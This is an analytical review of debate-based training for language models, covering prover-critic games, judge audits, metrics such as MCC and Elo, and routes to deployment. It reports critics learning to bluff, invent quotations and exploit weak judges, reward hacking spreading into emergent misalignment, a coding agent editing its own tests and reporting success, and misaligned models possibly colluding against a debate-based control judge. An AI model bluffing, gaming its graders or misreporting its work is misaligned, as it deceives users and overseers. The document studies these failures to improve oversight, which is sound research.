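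Guan and Hou are right that good incentives in theory do not guarantee that gradient training will find the intended behaviour, but their experiment is weak evidence for this. They conclude that the players converged to uninformative strategies, but the prover's behaviour hardly moved from the starting model, so it had not converged to anything. They themselves say that a frozen prover would probably have performed about as well. On the published schedule, the 1-billion-parameter prover received at most 20 updates, and each claim produced only three debates. If those three formed a group and the prover won 10% of the time, about 73% of groups would have had identical rewards.

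Guan and Hou say the failure is structural and not a result of small scale, yet the limitations they list include small models, shallow debates and noisy verdicts on the final claims. The estimator never came close to the accurate play that the theory assumes, so the experiment did not really test the theory. To address this, they propose making the final verdicts reliable, training the estimator separately until its probabilities are accurate, and only then letting both players learn together.

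A much simpler game gives better evidence that the rules can determine the outcome of training. In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021), a prover sends a message about an input and a verifier uses it to make a prediction. The paper compares two versions of this game with the same players and learning method. It proves that gradient descent leads to informative messages in the first. In the second, one player commits to a strategy and the other responds, and the prover ends up sending messages that reveal nothing about the input.

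### Protocol, judge or optimiser

Empty criticism earns reward because the judge makes errors. A faultless judge would give the critic zero for any objection to a correct solution, however long or emphatic. But a better judge may only delay the problem. In the Qwen run, even a judge whose verdicts were almost perfect at the start came to reject more correct solutions during training.

The protocol determines which player can exploit those errors more easily. A critic that sees the solution first, is always rewarded for a rejection and speaks last has more opportunities than the proposer. The Qwen team blames the protocol mainly because the same behaviour appeared with both judges. In *RLAC* (Wu et al., 2026), by contrast, the critic names one fact that is probably wrong and an external validator checks it, so the critic isn't rewarded for an empty accusation. Critics that kept learning worked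 better than fixed ones in that paper's experiments on factual writing and code, so training a critic against a generator is not unstable in itself. However, debate is meant for questions that have no such validator. The Qwen team proposes penalising critiques that the proposer exposes as empty, but the judge would still have to decide which ones those are.

Of the possible causes of imbalance, the optimiser has the least evidence against it. A smaller learning rate limits drift but doesn't change which player has the advantage, and the critics that dominated had learned what their rewards encouraged. The prover–estimator runs may have had an optimisation problem, but the result was a lack of learning rather than a loss of balance. A developer whose critic wins nearly every debate should therefore shorten the critiques or improve the judge before changing the training algorithm. A useful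 next experiment would remove the word limit and use a stronger judge. If the critic still took over, neither a better judge nor a slower learning rate would be enough, and the protocol would need to change.

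## Measuring progress when the reward is relative

In verifiable-reward training, a rising reward means that the policy answers more questions correctly. In debate training, the proposer's reward also depends on the critic it happens to face. A simple model gives each player a strength after $n$ updates, $a_n$ for the proposer and $c_n$ for the critic, and sets the proposer's chance of winning to

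$$\Pr(\text{proposer wins})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a_n-c_n)}}.$$

If both players improve by the same amount, the win rate stays the same, as it would if neither had learned anything. It can also stay flat while the players cycle through strategies, each beating the opponent's last strategy and losing to the next. A change in the reward is almost as hard to interpret. When the proposer starts losing more often, the critic may have learned either to find real errors or to bluff.

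Developers therefore need other measurements, most of which require some questions with known answers. These don't have to be the questions used in training.

### An audit before training

Before training begins, a developer can test whether a critic would help the judge. The proposer answers a few hundred questions with known answers. The judge labels each answer as correct or wrong on its own, the critic does the same, and the judge labels the answers again after reading the critiques.

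Each set of labels gives four counts. Let $TP$ be the number of correct answers accepted and $FN$ the number rejected, and let $FP$ be the number of wrong answers accepted and $TN$ the number rejected. Macro-F1 is

$$\frac12\left(\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}+\frac{2\,TN}{2\,TN+FP+FN}\right).$$

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) amounts to a large audit of this kind. It covered 976 competitive-programming problems and the 120 visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, always pairing a stronger debater with a weaker judge. The critic could agree with the proposer. Debate was compared with consultancy, which in this study meant the proposer defended its own answer. It was also compared with a setup where the judge saw only the answer, which is closer to single-player judge training. The table gives changes in macro-F1 in points, where one point is 0.01.

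| Debater / judge | Task | Solved alone | Debate minus consultancy | Critique minus answer only | Judge checks for itself: answer only → with critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 74% / 65% | +14.0 | +18.5 | 94% → 97% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 63% / 13% | +14.0 | +17.7 | 78% → 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 61% / 29% | +15.7 | +14.0 | 98% → 100% |
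| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 68% / 59% | +1.4 | −1.6 | 67% → 16% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Programming | 65% / 52% | −0.2 | +2.3 | 61% → 25% |

Debate helped on the first three pairings and made no significant difference on the other two. These null results rule out only large benefits, since the study would probably have missed an improvement of less than 3 to 5 points.

In the three successful pairings, the critic labelled answers more accurately than the judge did alone. In the other two, the gpt-oss critic was slightly less accurate than its judge, and the smaller Qwen critic was only 0.7 points more accurate. All five debaters checked answers better than they produced them, so that ability alone is not enough for debate to succeed.

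The last column concerns the judge's behaviour, and its percentages cover correct verdicts only. Elasky and colleagues scored samples of transcripts with a questionnaire that recorded whether the judge worked through the problem itself. When a critique was present, the two judges that gained nothing mostly summarised the arguments instead of checking them.

A developer should want a judge that checks, but there is only weak evidence that checking is a separate condition for success. Both conditions failed on the same two of the five pairings, so we can't tell which one mattered. The gpt-oss judge was also about as accurate when it checked 16% of the time as when it checked 67%. Failing to check did little harm against an untrained critic, but it would probably do far more in training, where the critic earns reward for every rejection and can learn to invent claims that the judge will repeat.

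The successful pairings have a similar problem. After reading the critiques, those judges scored within three points of the critic's own macro-F1, almost what they would have scored by copying the critic's opinion. That opinion may not stay informative. By the end of Google DeepMind's run, the critic objected to nearly every solution. If 75 of 100 answers are correct, a critic that calls all 100 wrong has a macro-F1 of only 0.20. An audit can therefore show that debate is worth trying with a particular critic and judge, but the developer has to keep measuring the verdicts after training begins.

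Poor prompts can also make an audit too favourable to debate. The original judge prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and construct its own test cases. When Elasky and colleagues removed these instructions for the larger Qwen pairing, the advantage of debate over consultancy fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points. With a larger judge and the original prompt, it fell to 3.3 points. With both changes, it was 1.9 points and no longer significant. The debate scores stayed between 0.83 and 0.85, while the consultancy scores rose. A developer should therefore put as much effort into the single-player prompt as into the debate prompt. Neither judge prompt was better for every judge, since the simpler one made the gpt-oss judge worse, partly because more of its verdicts were badly formatted.

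The audit can leave out rebuttals, which matter mainly once training has taught the critic to bluff. On the three successful pairings, the judge gave the same verdict with and without rebuttals in 94% to 99% of cases.

Wrong labels are a greater danger. In earlier experiments by the same researchers on BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks, the judge accepted 90% of wrong answers after a debate, compared with 30% when it saw only the answer. The researchers traced the problem to the benchmark, and an automated review then flagged 646 of the tasks for faults such as ambiguous descriptions or tests that rejected valid programs. If the tests are wrong, a judge's audit score falls when it accepts a good argument.

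To test how well the judge performs under some pressure, still without training, a developer can add the best-of-N trials that Gould and colleagues used.

### Human judges and model judges

The audit has to use the judge that will later give the rewards, because judges can respond very differently to the same debates. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) compares people with language models. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten little-known developments in science and technology, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides in turns of at most 100 words.

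Each judge chose a statement before the debate and again afterwards. The study had 507 human participants in five conditions, including consultancy and group discussion, and about half the people in each condition began with a false general belief about the topic. The model judges below received no instructions about what to believe.

| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate | p-value |
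|---|---|---|---|
| Individual people | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | 0.068 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below 0.01 |

People who heard a single consultant went from 51.3% to 48.8%, so debate looks better for human judges. But this result is less certain than the 16-point gain from debate suggests. The debate percentages match a group of 92 people. If the group was that size, the 95% interval around its final 57.6% runs from about 47% to 68%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. The group also started below 50%, so part of its gain could have come from people who gave up a false belief and then guessed. The consultancy percentages suggest a group of 80 people. If both group sizes are right, the nine-point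 difference between the groups after the session has a standard error of about 7.6 points.

The title's claim about models is too broad, since GPT-5.2 improved. Most of the commercial models probably knew the facts already and had little room to improve. In another condition, where the researchers instructed models to hold a false belief, debate lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 13.1% to 8.1% and raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 3.5% to 20.2%. Each model had instructions to answer from the assigned viewpoint but also to change its mind if the debate was convincing, so the results partly measure how a model handles conflicting instructions.

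All five commercial models were still more accurate than the human group after the debates, so the study is weak evidence for replacing a model judge with people on questions like these. It does show that a developer cannot assume a protocol that helps one judge will help another, even a more knowledgeable one.

### Matches between checkpoints

During training, the developer can save copies of the players at regular intervals and have copies from different stages debate each other, which is called cross-play. The grids below use invented numbers to show the proposer's win rate in three runs. Each cell lists the win rates of the early, middle and late proposers, in that order, against the critic named in the row.

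| Opponent | Both players improve | Neither player learns | The players cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early critic | 50%, 73%, 88% | 50%, 50%, 50% | 50%, 73%, 27% |
| Middle critic | 27%, 50%, 73% | 50%, 50%, 50% | 27%, 50%, 73% |
| Late critic | 12%, 27%, 50% | 50%, 50%, 50% | 73%, 27%, 50% |

The ordinary reward curve includes only matches between players from the same stage of training, where the win rate stays at 50%. Progress is visible in a table of the proposer's win rates across stages, with later proposers further right and later critics further down. When both players improve, the win rate rises from left to right along each row, because later proposers do better against the same critic, and falls from top to bottom down each column, because later critics do better against the same proposer.

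Improvement and cycling give different results only in matches between early and late players. A developer who compares only neighbouring checkpoints could therefore mistake a slow cycle for steady progress.

In a debate run with a 100-word limit on critiques, Kenton and colleagues tested each player against opponents from 5% earlier and 5% later in the run. The proposer kept improving against a fixed critic until about 40% of the way through the run, while the critic improved against a fixed proposer only until about 25%. So the proposer apparently kept learning for a while after the critic had largely stopped. Matches between the newest players and those from the start, the first quarter and the middle of the run would also help to reveal slower cycles.

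Cross-play takes fairly little compute in a two-turn debate, because the solution does not depend on the critic and every critic can respond to the same solutions. With ten checkpoints and 200 questions, the proposers write 2,000 solutions and the critics write 20,000 critiques, about as many critiques as in 39 training steps with 512 debates each. Each cell would still have a standard error of up to 3.5 points, so small differences between neighbouring cells could easily be noise.

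### Elo ratings

Elo ratings, best known from chess, reduce a grid of this kind to one number per player. If players $i$ and $j$ have ratings $R_i$ and $R_j$, the predicted probability that $i$ wins is

$$P_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+10^{-(R_i-R_j)/400}}.$$

This is the strength model from the beginning of the section, rescaled so that a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one.

Arnesen and colleagues ran a round-robin tournament in which every checkpoint debated every other. Their players had assigned answers, and the correct answer is usually easier to defend, so each pair debated every question twice, swapping sides for the second debate. A checkpoint won if the judge's average confidence in it over the two debates was above 50%. The researchers then fitted the ratings that best explained all the results and converted them into win rates against an average opponent.

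The rise from 31% to 67% during training corresponds to a gain of about 260 points. From that gain, the formula predicts that the final model would beat the initial one 82% of the time, close to the reported 82.5%.

In a proposer–critic debate, the two roles need separate ratings, because a checkpoint may be a much better critic than proposer. To compare two checkpoints overall, a developer can have each play both roles on the same questions.

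A rating is easier to plot than a grid but hides cycles. In the cycling example above, every player wins half of its matches, so all the ratings are equal and the formula predicts a 50% win rate for every match, although most of the actual rates are 27% or 73%. A developer should check the predictions against the results for each pair of players before trusting the ratings. Ratings also depend on the pool of players. Adding many weak early checkpoints raises the final model's average win rate without any change to the model.

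Cross-play and Elo don't require known answers, so they can compare training methods on any task. Arnesen and colleagues used head-to-head matches to choose a reward. Models trained on the logarithm of the judge's confidence won 41% of matches against models trained on the confidence itself. But a judge decides all of these matches, so a player can gain rating points by fooling the judge.

### Scoring the judge's verdicts

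To find out whether wins still go to correct answers, the developer has to compare verdicts with known answers. Kenton and colleagues use the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC:

$$\mathrm{MCC}=\frac{TP\cdot TN-FP\cdot FN}{\sqrt{n_{\text{accepted}}\;n_{\text{correct}}\;n_{\text{wrong}}\;n_{\text{rejected}}}}.$$

Each $n$ is the number of answers that the judge accepted, that it rejected, that were correct, or that were wrong. The coefficient is 1 if every verdict is right, 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to correctness, and −1 if every verdict is wrong. If the judge accepts or rejects every answer, the formula gives 0/0, and the usual convention is to record 0.

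Suppose the proposer gives 75 correct answers in 100. Early in training, the judge accepts 70 of the correct answers and 10 of the 25 wrong ones. Then $TP=70$, $FN=5$, $FP=10$ and $TN=15$, so

$$\mathrm{MCC}=\frac{70\cdot15-10\cdot5}{\sqrt{80\cdot75\cdot25\cdot20}}\approx0.58.$$

Later, after the critic has become more persuasive, the judge accepts only 20 correct answers and 2 wrong ones:

$$\mathrm{MCC}=\frac{20\cdot23-2\cdot55}{\sqrt{22\cdot75\cdot25\cdot78}}\approx0.20.$$

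The proposer's accuracy is 75% in both cases, but its share of wins has fallen from 80% to 22% because the judge has become much worse. A developer who saw only the reward might attribute the drop to the proposer.

The later judge could still train the proposer, though more slowly. It accepts 27% of correct answers and 8% of wrong ones, so a correct answer earns 0.19 more on average than a wrong one. With the earlier judge, the difference was 0.53. In the Qwen run described in *Research update* (Wells, Velja and colleagues, 2026), the proposer likewise improved while the judge rejected more and more correct solutions.

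The example also shows why a developer should record the two acceptance rates alongside the MCC. Let $t$ be the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, $f$ the share of wrong answers it accepts, $\pi$ the proposer's accuracy and $q$ the overall share accepted. Rearranging the formula gives

$$\mathrm{MCC}=(t-f)\sqrt{\frac{\pi(1-\pi)}{q(1-q)}}.$$

The difference $t-f$ is the extra reward for a correct answer, and the square root depends partly on the proposer's accuracy. If that accuracy rose from 75% to 95% and the early judge kept the same acceptance rates, the MCC would fall from 0.58 to 0.40.

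Kenton and colleagues define judge exploitation as a falling MCC, so this effect could lead a developer to mistake a successful run on an easier task for an exploited judge. It probably did not distort their own results much, because the same calculation changes the MCC by less than 0.01 over the range from 65% to 74%, roughly the improvement in their debate runs.

How fast the MCC falls may be a more useful measure for a developer than its level. In the Google DeepMind experiments with a weakened judge and a rebuttal, the MCC started lower than with the normal judge but fell at a similar rate, and the proposer reached nearly the same accuracy. The researchers suggest that the rate may matter more for keeping accuracy stable, although a low level still slows learning.

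MCC has an advantage over macro-F1 here because a judge that guesses can't raise it by accepting fewer answers. If half of the answers are correct, such a judge has a macro-F1 of 0.50 when it accepts half of the answers and about 0.40 when it accepts 90%, but its MCC is 0 in both cases. Since critics mainly make judges accept fewer answers, a change in macro-F1 may partly reflect that shift. The shift does not fully explain the gains in the audit above, because plain accuracy also rose by 7.6 to 10.9 points on the three successful pairings.

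### Choosing a checkpoint without the answers

At the end of a run, the developer has to pick one of dozens of checkpoints, and the reward is a poor guide. In Google DeepMind's single-player runs, Kenton and colleagues saw the reward keep rising after accuracy had peaked, so the checkpoint with the highest reward would have been one of those that exploited it most.

A small set of similar questions with known answers is the best substitute. The developer can track the proposer's accuracy and the judge's acceptance rates on it and stop training when they get worse. The set must stay out of training, and the judge may still fail on the unlabelled questions first, for example because they are longer or more open to interpretation.

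Without such a set, the developer can decide in advance to stop some time after cross-play results flatten. This would have worked well at Google DeepMind, where cross-play results and validation accuracy both levelled off around 40% of the way through the run. But this was one run on one task, and the researchers looked at the matches afterwards instead of using them to stop training. Flat cross-play results would also look the same whether the players had learned all they could about mathematics or had both settled on tricks.

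The transcripts can provide an earlier warning. A program can count the two signs seen in the single-player runs (invented remarks by the judge and shrinking evaluations) without needing the correct answers. It can only count behaviour that somebody has thought to look for, so a developer should also read a random sample of debates from each stage. If none of these signs clearly favours an earlier checkpoint, the last one is a reasonable choice under debate but risky under single-player judge training.

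### An unfamiliar judge and an ordinary test

A judge that took no part in training can help show whether the policy has learned to argue well or only to appeal to the training judge. The developer gives both judges the same debates from every checkpoint. If the training judge's approval keeps rising while the new judge's stays level or falls, the policy has probably learned to exploit the training judge.

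The GPT-4o comparison by Arnesen and colleagues was a fairly mild version of this test, because both judges were OpenAI models and may share weaknesses. It also relied on the correlation between the judges' win rates, which would be perfect even if the second judge accepted half as many answers as the first at every checkpoint. It is therefore better to choose a second judge from another developer and, where a labelled sample exists, to compare the judges' acceptance rates on correct and wrong answers.

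Carro and colleagues offer some support for using different models. When panels of seven model judges discussed a debate, accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3% in mixed panels and fell from 50.9% to 48.1% in panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4. The mixed panels also had different demographic personas, so the improvement may not come from mixing models alone.

The most direct test is to run the trained policy on an ordinary single-model test suite, with no critic or judge, and have a program score its first answer to each question. The baselines on the same tests are the starting model and models given single-player judge training or verifiable-reward training with the same amount of computation. The critic's tricks cannot affect this score, which can also be compared with published figures for other models.

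Kenton and colleagues score the proposer's first answer on held-out problems from the collection they trained on. Their solution prompt warns the model that an opponent will scrutinise its work. They report no results on other benchmarks or with an ordinary prompt, so it is unclear how much of the improvement would carry over to normal use.

To detect a two-point difference at an accuracy of about 74%, with a standard error of one point on the difference, such a test needs about 3,800 questions per model if the two models answer different questions. If they answer the same questions and are both right or both wrong on 90% of them, about 1,000 are enough. A competition with 30 problems cannot show a gain of the size reported at Google DeepMind, however many times the models attempt it, because repeated attempts do not add new problems.

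### Tasks with no checkable answer

No published debate run has measured improvement on the tasks debate is meant for, such as open-ended research or summaries of very long documents. Cross-play, Elo and a second judge can all be used on these tasks, but they measure persuasion. MCC, macro-F1 and first-answer accuracy can be computed only when the correct answer is known.

Even in mathematics, a correct final answer can come from bad reasoning. In pilot debates, Elasky and colleagues saw a critic approve a wrong answer after checking the arithmetic but not the interpretation of the problem. In another debate, the final answer was right, but the critic accepted the main step of the argument without a proof. A score based on final answers would count the second debate as a complete success. The researchers suggest grading with a rubric, a list of criteria for a good response. If another language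 model applies the rubric, the policy may learn to exploit that model too.

Expert grading of a small sample is slower but more trustworthy. Experts can grade the proposer's first answers without seeing the debates, so the critic cannot influence their grades. Developers could also insert known errors into good research plans or summaries and measure how often the critic finds them and the judge accepts the criticism. This would test whether the critic is useful, though inserted errors may be easier to find than those a trained proposer makes.

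Non-expert judgements would be cheaper, but they are often wrong. In a study by Carro and colleagues, 61.3% of people who read a debate and judged it alone or before a group discussion chose the true statement. Keeping only answers given with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 raised this to 75.0%, but discarded nearly three quarters of the judgements. With one label in four still wrong, a developer could detect a large change in the policy, but would need a very large sample to detect a gain of two points.

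## Turning a debate-trained policy into an assistant

An assistant answers its user directly, with no opponent and usually no judge. At deployment, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind keep the proposer's first response and discard the critic, the judge and any rebuttal. These served only to make the training reward more accurate.

After debate training, the policy can be used as an ordinary model. It answers a question $q$ with a single generation $y_1$, sampled from $\pi_\theta(y_1\mid q)$, that contains private reasoning followed by a visible solution. Single-player judge training and verifiable-reward training produce the same format, so the serving software needs no changes.

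The format is therefore not a problem. But the policy learned to write this response under a prompt that users don't send, and Google DeepMind's runs also trained the same weights to write the critiques.

### A prompt that no user sends

The solution prompt that Kenton and colleagues published tells the proposer that it is in a debate. It warns that an opponent called Bob will look for any error, however subtle, and that the judge may be less capable than the proposer and will rely entirely on the proposer's explanation. To win, the proposer must make its reasoning "exceptionally legible, robust, and easy for the judge to follow".

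Training improves responses sampled from $\pi_\theta(y_1\mid d,q)$, where $d$ is this announcement, but users receive responses sampled from $\pi_\theta(y_1\mid q)$. What a model learns under one prompt usually carries over to similar prompts, but the reward doesn't require this. For example, a model could learn to check its work carefully only when the prompt says that someone else will check it too.

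A developer could put the announcement into the assistant's hidden instructions, but the model would then write for a judge who does not exist. Leaving the announcement out of some or all of the training prompts seems cleaner. The critic and the judge still read every solution, so the reward works as before, and the policy has to learn from its rewards that careless work loses. Other results from the same run suggest that it would, because rewards overrode instructions for the critic to confirm correct solutions and for the proposer to answer wrongly. The wording of the proposer's prompt therefore probably matters mainly at the start of training. A developer can easily test a finished model for dependence on the announcement by comparing its answers to the same questions with and without it.

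The prompt also states that all questions are solvable, which is a bad thing for an assistant to learn. The rewards reinforce this, because a solution without a marked final answer receives a negative score while a guess that the judge rejects receives zero. Guessing therefore always scores higher than admitting uncertainty. Users often leave out necessary information, and the best reply may be to ask for it. To teach this through debate, a developer would need training questions with missing information and a rule that lets the judge accept a request for clarification.

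### Leakage between roles

If the two players shared weights, discarding the critic at deployment removes only its prompt. The assistant is still the model that was rewarded for bluffing as the critic.

A user who pastes in a proof and asks for a review gives the model a question, a solution and a request for flaws, which is almost exactly what the critic saw in training. If the model learned as critic to object to nearly everything, it might invent errors in a correct proof.

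Debates with a rebuttal add a similar risk, that the assistant will learn to argue against valid criticism. The published rebuttal prompt instructs the proposer to try its hardest to argue against the critique, with no exception for correct critiques. A user who writes "I think your third step is wrong" puts the assistant in the proposer's position. The main runs at Google DeepMind had no rebuttal, so this concern applies mostly to the longer format that helped with a weakened judge.

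Leakage could also be more general. The developers' view that the critic's conduct hardly matters is hard to reconcile with their own reason for working on debate. Kenton and colleagues' blog post describes a coding agent that discovers it can edit the tests that grade it. They worry that if training rewards this often enough, the agent may come to act in general as though the ends justify the means. Their paper cites MacDiarmid and others (2025), who observed that reward hacking can lead to emergent misalignment, meaning misconduct well beyond the behaviour that was rewarded. By the developers' own account, the critic was hacking the judge. If such habits spread from one task to another, there is no obvious reason they should stay within one role.

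Debate training may not make the assistant bluff, because the model can learn to associate bluffing with the critic's prompt. Google DeepMind's results give this some support. A critic instructed to mislead the weakened judge invented errors later in training, yet the proposer's accuracy rose about as much as usual, even though both roles used the same weights. The proposer in the main debate runs also avoided the impersonation seen in single-player training. These results are evidence against severe leakage into mathematical solutions written under the debate prompt, but they provide little evidence about honesty in other kinds of conversation.

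The default critic prompt may have increased the risk because it explicitly told the critic to be honest, and the policy practised disregarding that instruction. The alternative prompt told the critic never to suggest that the solution was correct, so exaggeration was closer to following instructions, although inventing quotations went beyond them. Both prompts led to the same behaviour in debates, but they might affect the model differently outside them.

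Kenton and colleagues say that the two roles may interfere with each other but report no measurements of this. Some related evidence comes from an older OpenAI paper, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which trained one model from the GPT-4 family to solve grade-school mathematics problems in two roles. The model earned reward in the "helpful" role for correct solutions that convinced a much smaller verifier model, and in the "sneaky" role for wrong solutions that convinced it. The helpful role's accuracy fell towards the end of each training round, "potentially due to weight sharing" with the sneaky role.

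The reward itself offers another explanation. Let $V'$ be the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score in its batch. In the helpful role, the reward was

$$R=\begin{cases}V' & \text{if the solution is correct and } V'>0,\\ -V' & \text{if it is wrong and } V'>0,\\ -1 & \text{if } V'\le 0.\end{cases}$$

A wrong solution with $V'=0.3$ receives a reward of −0.3, while a correct one with $V'=-0.1$ receives −1. The model could therefore get a higher reward for a fairly convincing error than for an unconvincing correct answer, even if it never played the sneaky role. The researchers trained sneaky provers with separate weights to test the verifier, but that does not show how a helpful prover would have done alone.

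A direct test would compare three proposers after the same number of updates: one that shares weights with its critic, one whose critic has separate weights, and one trained without a critic. Each proposer would review correct solutions under a plain prompt, and a program could count the quotations the proposer made up. Each would also receive one valid and one invalid objection to its own answers. If only the first proposer invents errors in correct solutions or refuses to admit its own, the habit came from the shared weights.

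### Forgetting and legibility

Training on one narrow kind of text can also damage abilities unrelated to debate. Arnesen and colleagues tried to preserve their model's ability to follow instructions while teaching it the debate format. For every two regular samples, they added one example from Alpaca, a collection of instructions with suitable responses. They report no before-and-after test of that ability in the main text of their paper, so the 2:1 ratio is a reasonable starting point with little evidence behind it.

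A more welcome side effect would be answers that are easier for people to check. Kirchner and colleagues found that training only for correct answers made a model's solutions harder to check. The model began to solve each problem in several ways, and its solutions later became largely unintelligible, though still correct. Human contractors given 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at judging them.

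Training with the small verifier avoided this. After several rounds, the helpful role's solutions were correct more often than the starting model's and as easy for the contractors to judge. They were correct less often than solutions produced after training for correctness alone, and the researchers call this drop in accuracy a legibility tax.

A debate-trained proposer is under similar pressure, because a weaker judge has to follow its argument. But the OpenAI experiment relied on known answers and retrained its verifier every round, and Google DeepMind did not test whether people found its proposer's solutions easier to check. The legibility tax might be smaller under debate. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that requiring the model's working to be legible as well increased the tax in their experiment, whereas Google DeepMind's proposer reasons privately and explains itself afterwards.

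A stronger judge makes bluffing harder in debate, but it can also follow explanations that a human reader could not. In the OpenAI experiment, a verifier as large as the prover led to accurate solutions that were hard to read, although the researchers could not rule out poor training settings as the cause. A developer who chooses a strong judge should therefore test readability separately with human readers.

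### One model for solo answers and discussion

Training one model in two roles can improve the answers it gives alone if it is rewarded for correctness in both roles. *Learning from Self-Debate* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called Self-Debate Reinforcement Learning. The policy writes eight solutions to a mathematics problem. The trainer picks two, either at random or one for each of the two most common answers, and the policy reads both before writing another solution. A program compares the final answers from both rounds with the known answer, and both rounds train the same weights. There is no judge, and criticizing the earlier solutions earns no reward unless the new answer is correct.

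The table shows average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks when the trainer used the two most common answers. In the discussion, five copies of the model read one another's solutions, revise their own and vote.

| Starting model | Solo, ordinary training | Solo, self-debate training | Discussion, ordinary training | Discussion, self-debate training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.8% | 32.3% | 33.6% | 35.8% |
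| Qwen3-4B-Base | 51.1% | 52.4% | 52.9% | 57.7% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 52.7% | 56.3% | 53.6% | 61.6% |

The solo gains are less certain than the discussion gains. With random pairs, the 4-billion-parameter model's solo accuracy fell slightly, to 50.6%. For the two larger models, the second round also adds eight responses per question to the eight used in ordinary training, so part of the improvement may come from more training.

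These results show that a second role need not harm the first, but they do not reduce the risk from a critic that bluffs. The method may be more useful as a supplement to debate training. It lets the model practice weighing conflicting arguments on questions with known answers, without a stake in either side. A user who raises an objection would want an assistant to weigh it in the same way.

### The first response in chats and long tasks

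In a chat, the natural equivalent of the first response to a mathematics problem is the assistant's next message. The policy writes this message in response to the conversation so far, and the critic then attacks it in a part of the debate that no user sees. Each of the assistant's messages is thus a first response to a different conversation history.

This arrangement could also counteract the stubbornness that the policy may learn from rebuttals. Some training conversations could end with a user's objection to an earlier answer. The critic could then attack the assistant for denying a real error or for giving way to a mistaken user. But if the judge rules on one message at a time, a flattering message may win its debate and still steer the conversation in a bad direction. Debating whole conversations would expose this, but the trainer would need a simulated user, and a single verdict would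 have to cover many messages.

For an agent that uses tools, the choice is harder. Write its work as

$$\tau=(a_1,o_1,\dots,a_K,o_K,y),$$

where each $a_k$ is an action, each $o_k$ is what the tool returned, and $y$ is the final report. If the first response is only $y$, an agent can edit the tests, report that they all pass and leave the critic nothing to find. The first response should therefore include everything the agent does before the critic speaks, which means all of its actions as well as the report.

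The developer could also hold a debate about every action. With one critique per action and eight votes per critique, a task with 200 actions would need 200 critiques and 1,600 verdicts instead of one critique and eight verdicts. The critic would also have to assess each action before its consequences were known, when a sensible exploratory step can look like a waste of time. For most training, it seems better to treat the whole trajectory as the first response and let the critic choose which step to dispute.

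During training, the critic can safely object after the agent has deleted a database, because the deletion happens in a sandbox. A deployed agent has no critic and would delete a real database, so for actions that are hard to undo, the debate would have to take place before the agent acts.

Private reasoning is not part of the first response under any of these definitions, because neither the critic nor the judge reads it. A product that displays the model's reasoning therefore shows users text that was not checked in debate.

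### Routes into a product

Debate training can enter a product in at least four ways.

| Route | Which weights reach the user | Extra work per query | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One environment in general training | The policy that played both roles | None | Leakage from the critic |
| Specialist distilled into the main model | A separate model that copied first responses | None | Loss of some of the specialist's skill |
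| Critic with its own weights | The proposer only | None | A second trained model |
| Live debate for hard requests | Proposer and critic | Critiques and verdicts | A bluffing critic blocks good answers |

The first route is to add debates to the mixture of tasks on which a developer already trains its model. Kenton and colleagues expect verdicts from language models to become increasingly important in such training, because most tasks have some aspect that no program can check. Debate would supply the reward for those tasks, while programs continued to score the rest. The other tasks would also protect the model's ordinary abilities, as the Alpaca examples were meant to do. But Google DeepMind cut the learning rate by three quarters for stability, and in a mixed run that would slow learning on every other task too. The developer could instead give debates a smaller weight in each batch,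 but the published runs do not show whether that is enough to keep training stable.

Distillation separates the two jobs. The developer trains a specialist through debate, collects its first responses and trains the main model to reproduce them. If $\phi$ denotes the main model's weights, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi)=-\mathbb{E}_{q,\;y_1\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid d,q)}\big[\log\pi_\phi(y_1\mid q)\big].$$

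Distillation also removes the mismatch between the training prompt and the user's, because only the specialist reads the announcement $d$. No critiques or rebuttals enter the data. The main model can still copy bad habits from the solutions, such as unjustified shortcuts, and the specialist's private reasoning may discuss Bob and the judge. Without that reasoning, the main model could fail to learn much of the skill, so the developer would probably have to filter or rewrite it. Distillation still seems the most cautious route for a first product, because people can inspect the data before the main model learns from it.

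Giving the critic its own weights takes more memory and software, but it lets the developer delete everything the critic learned. A frozen critic would achieve the same with less memory, if it worked well enough in training. Neither option helps with habits the proposer picks up from its own rebuttals.

The fourth route is to keep running debates after release. Kenton and colleagues mention this as a form of AI control, which means limiting the harm that a possibly misaligned model can do. They suggest first training the models through debate, then occasionally running a full debate to catch undesirable behaviour. However, models that were already misaligned might collude to fool the judge.

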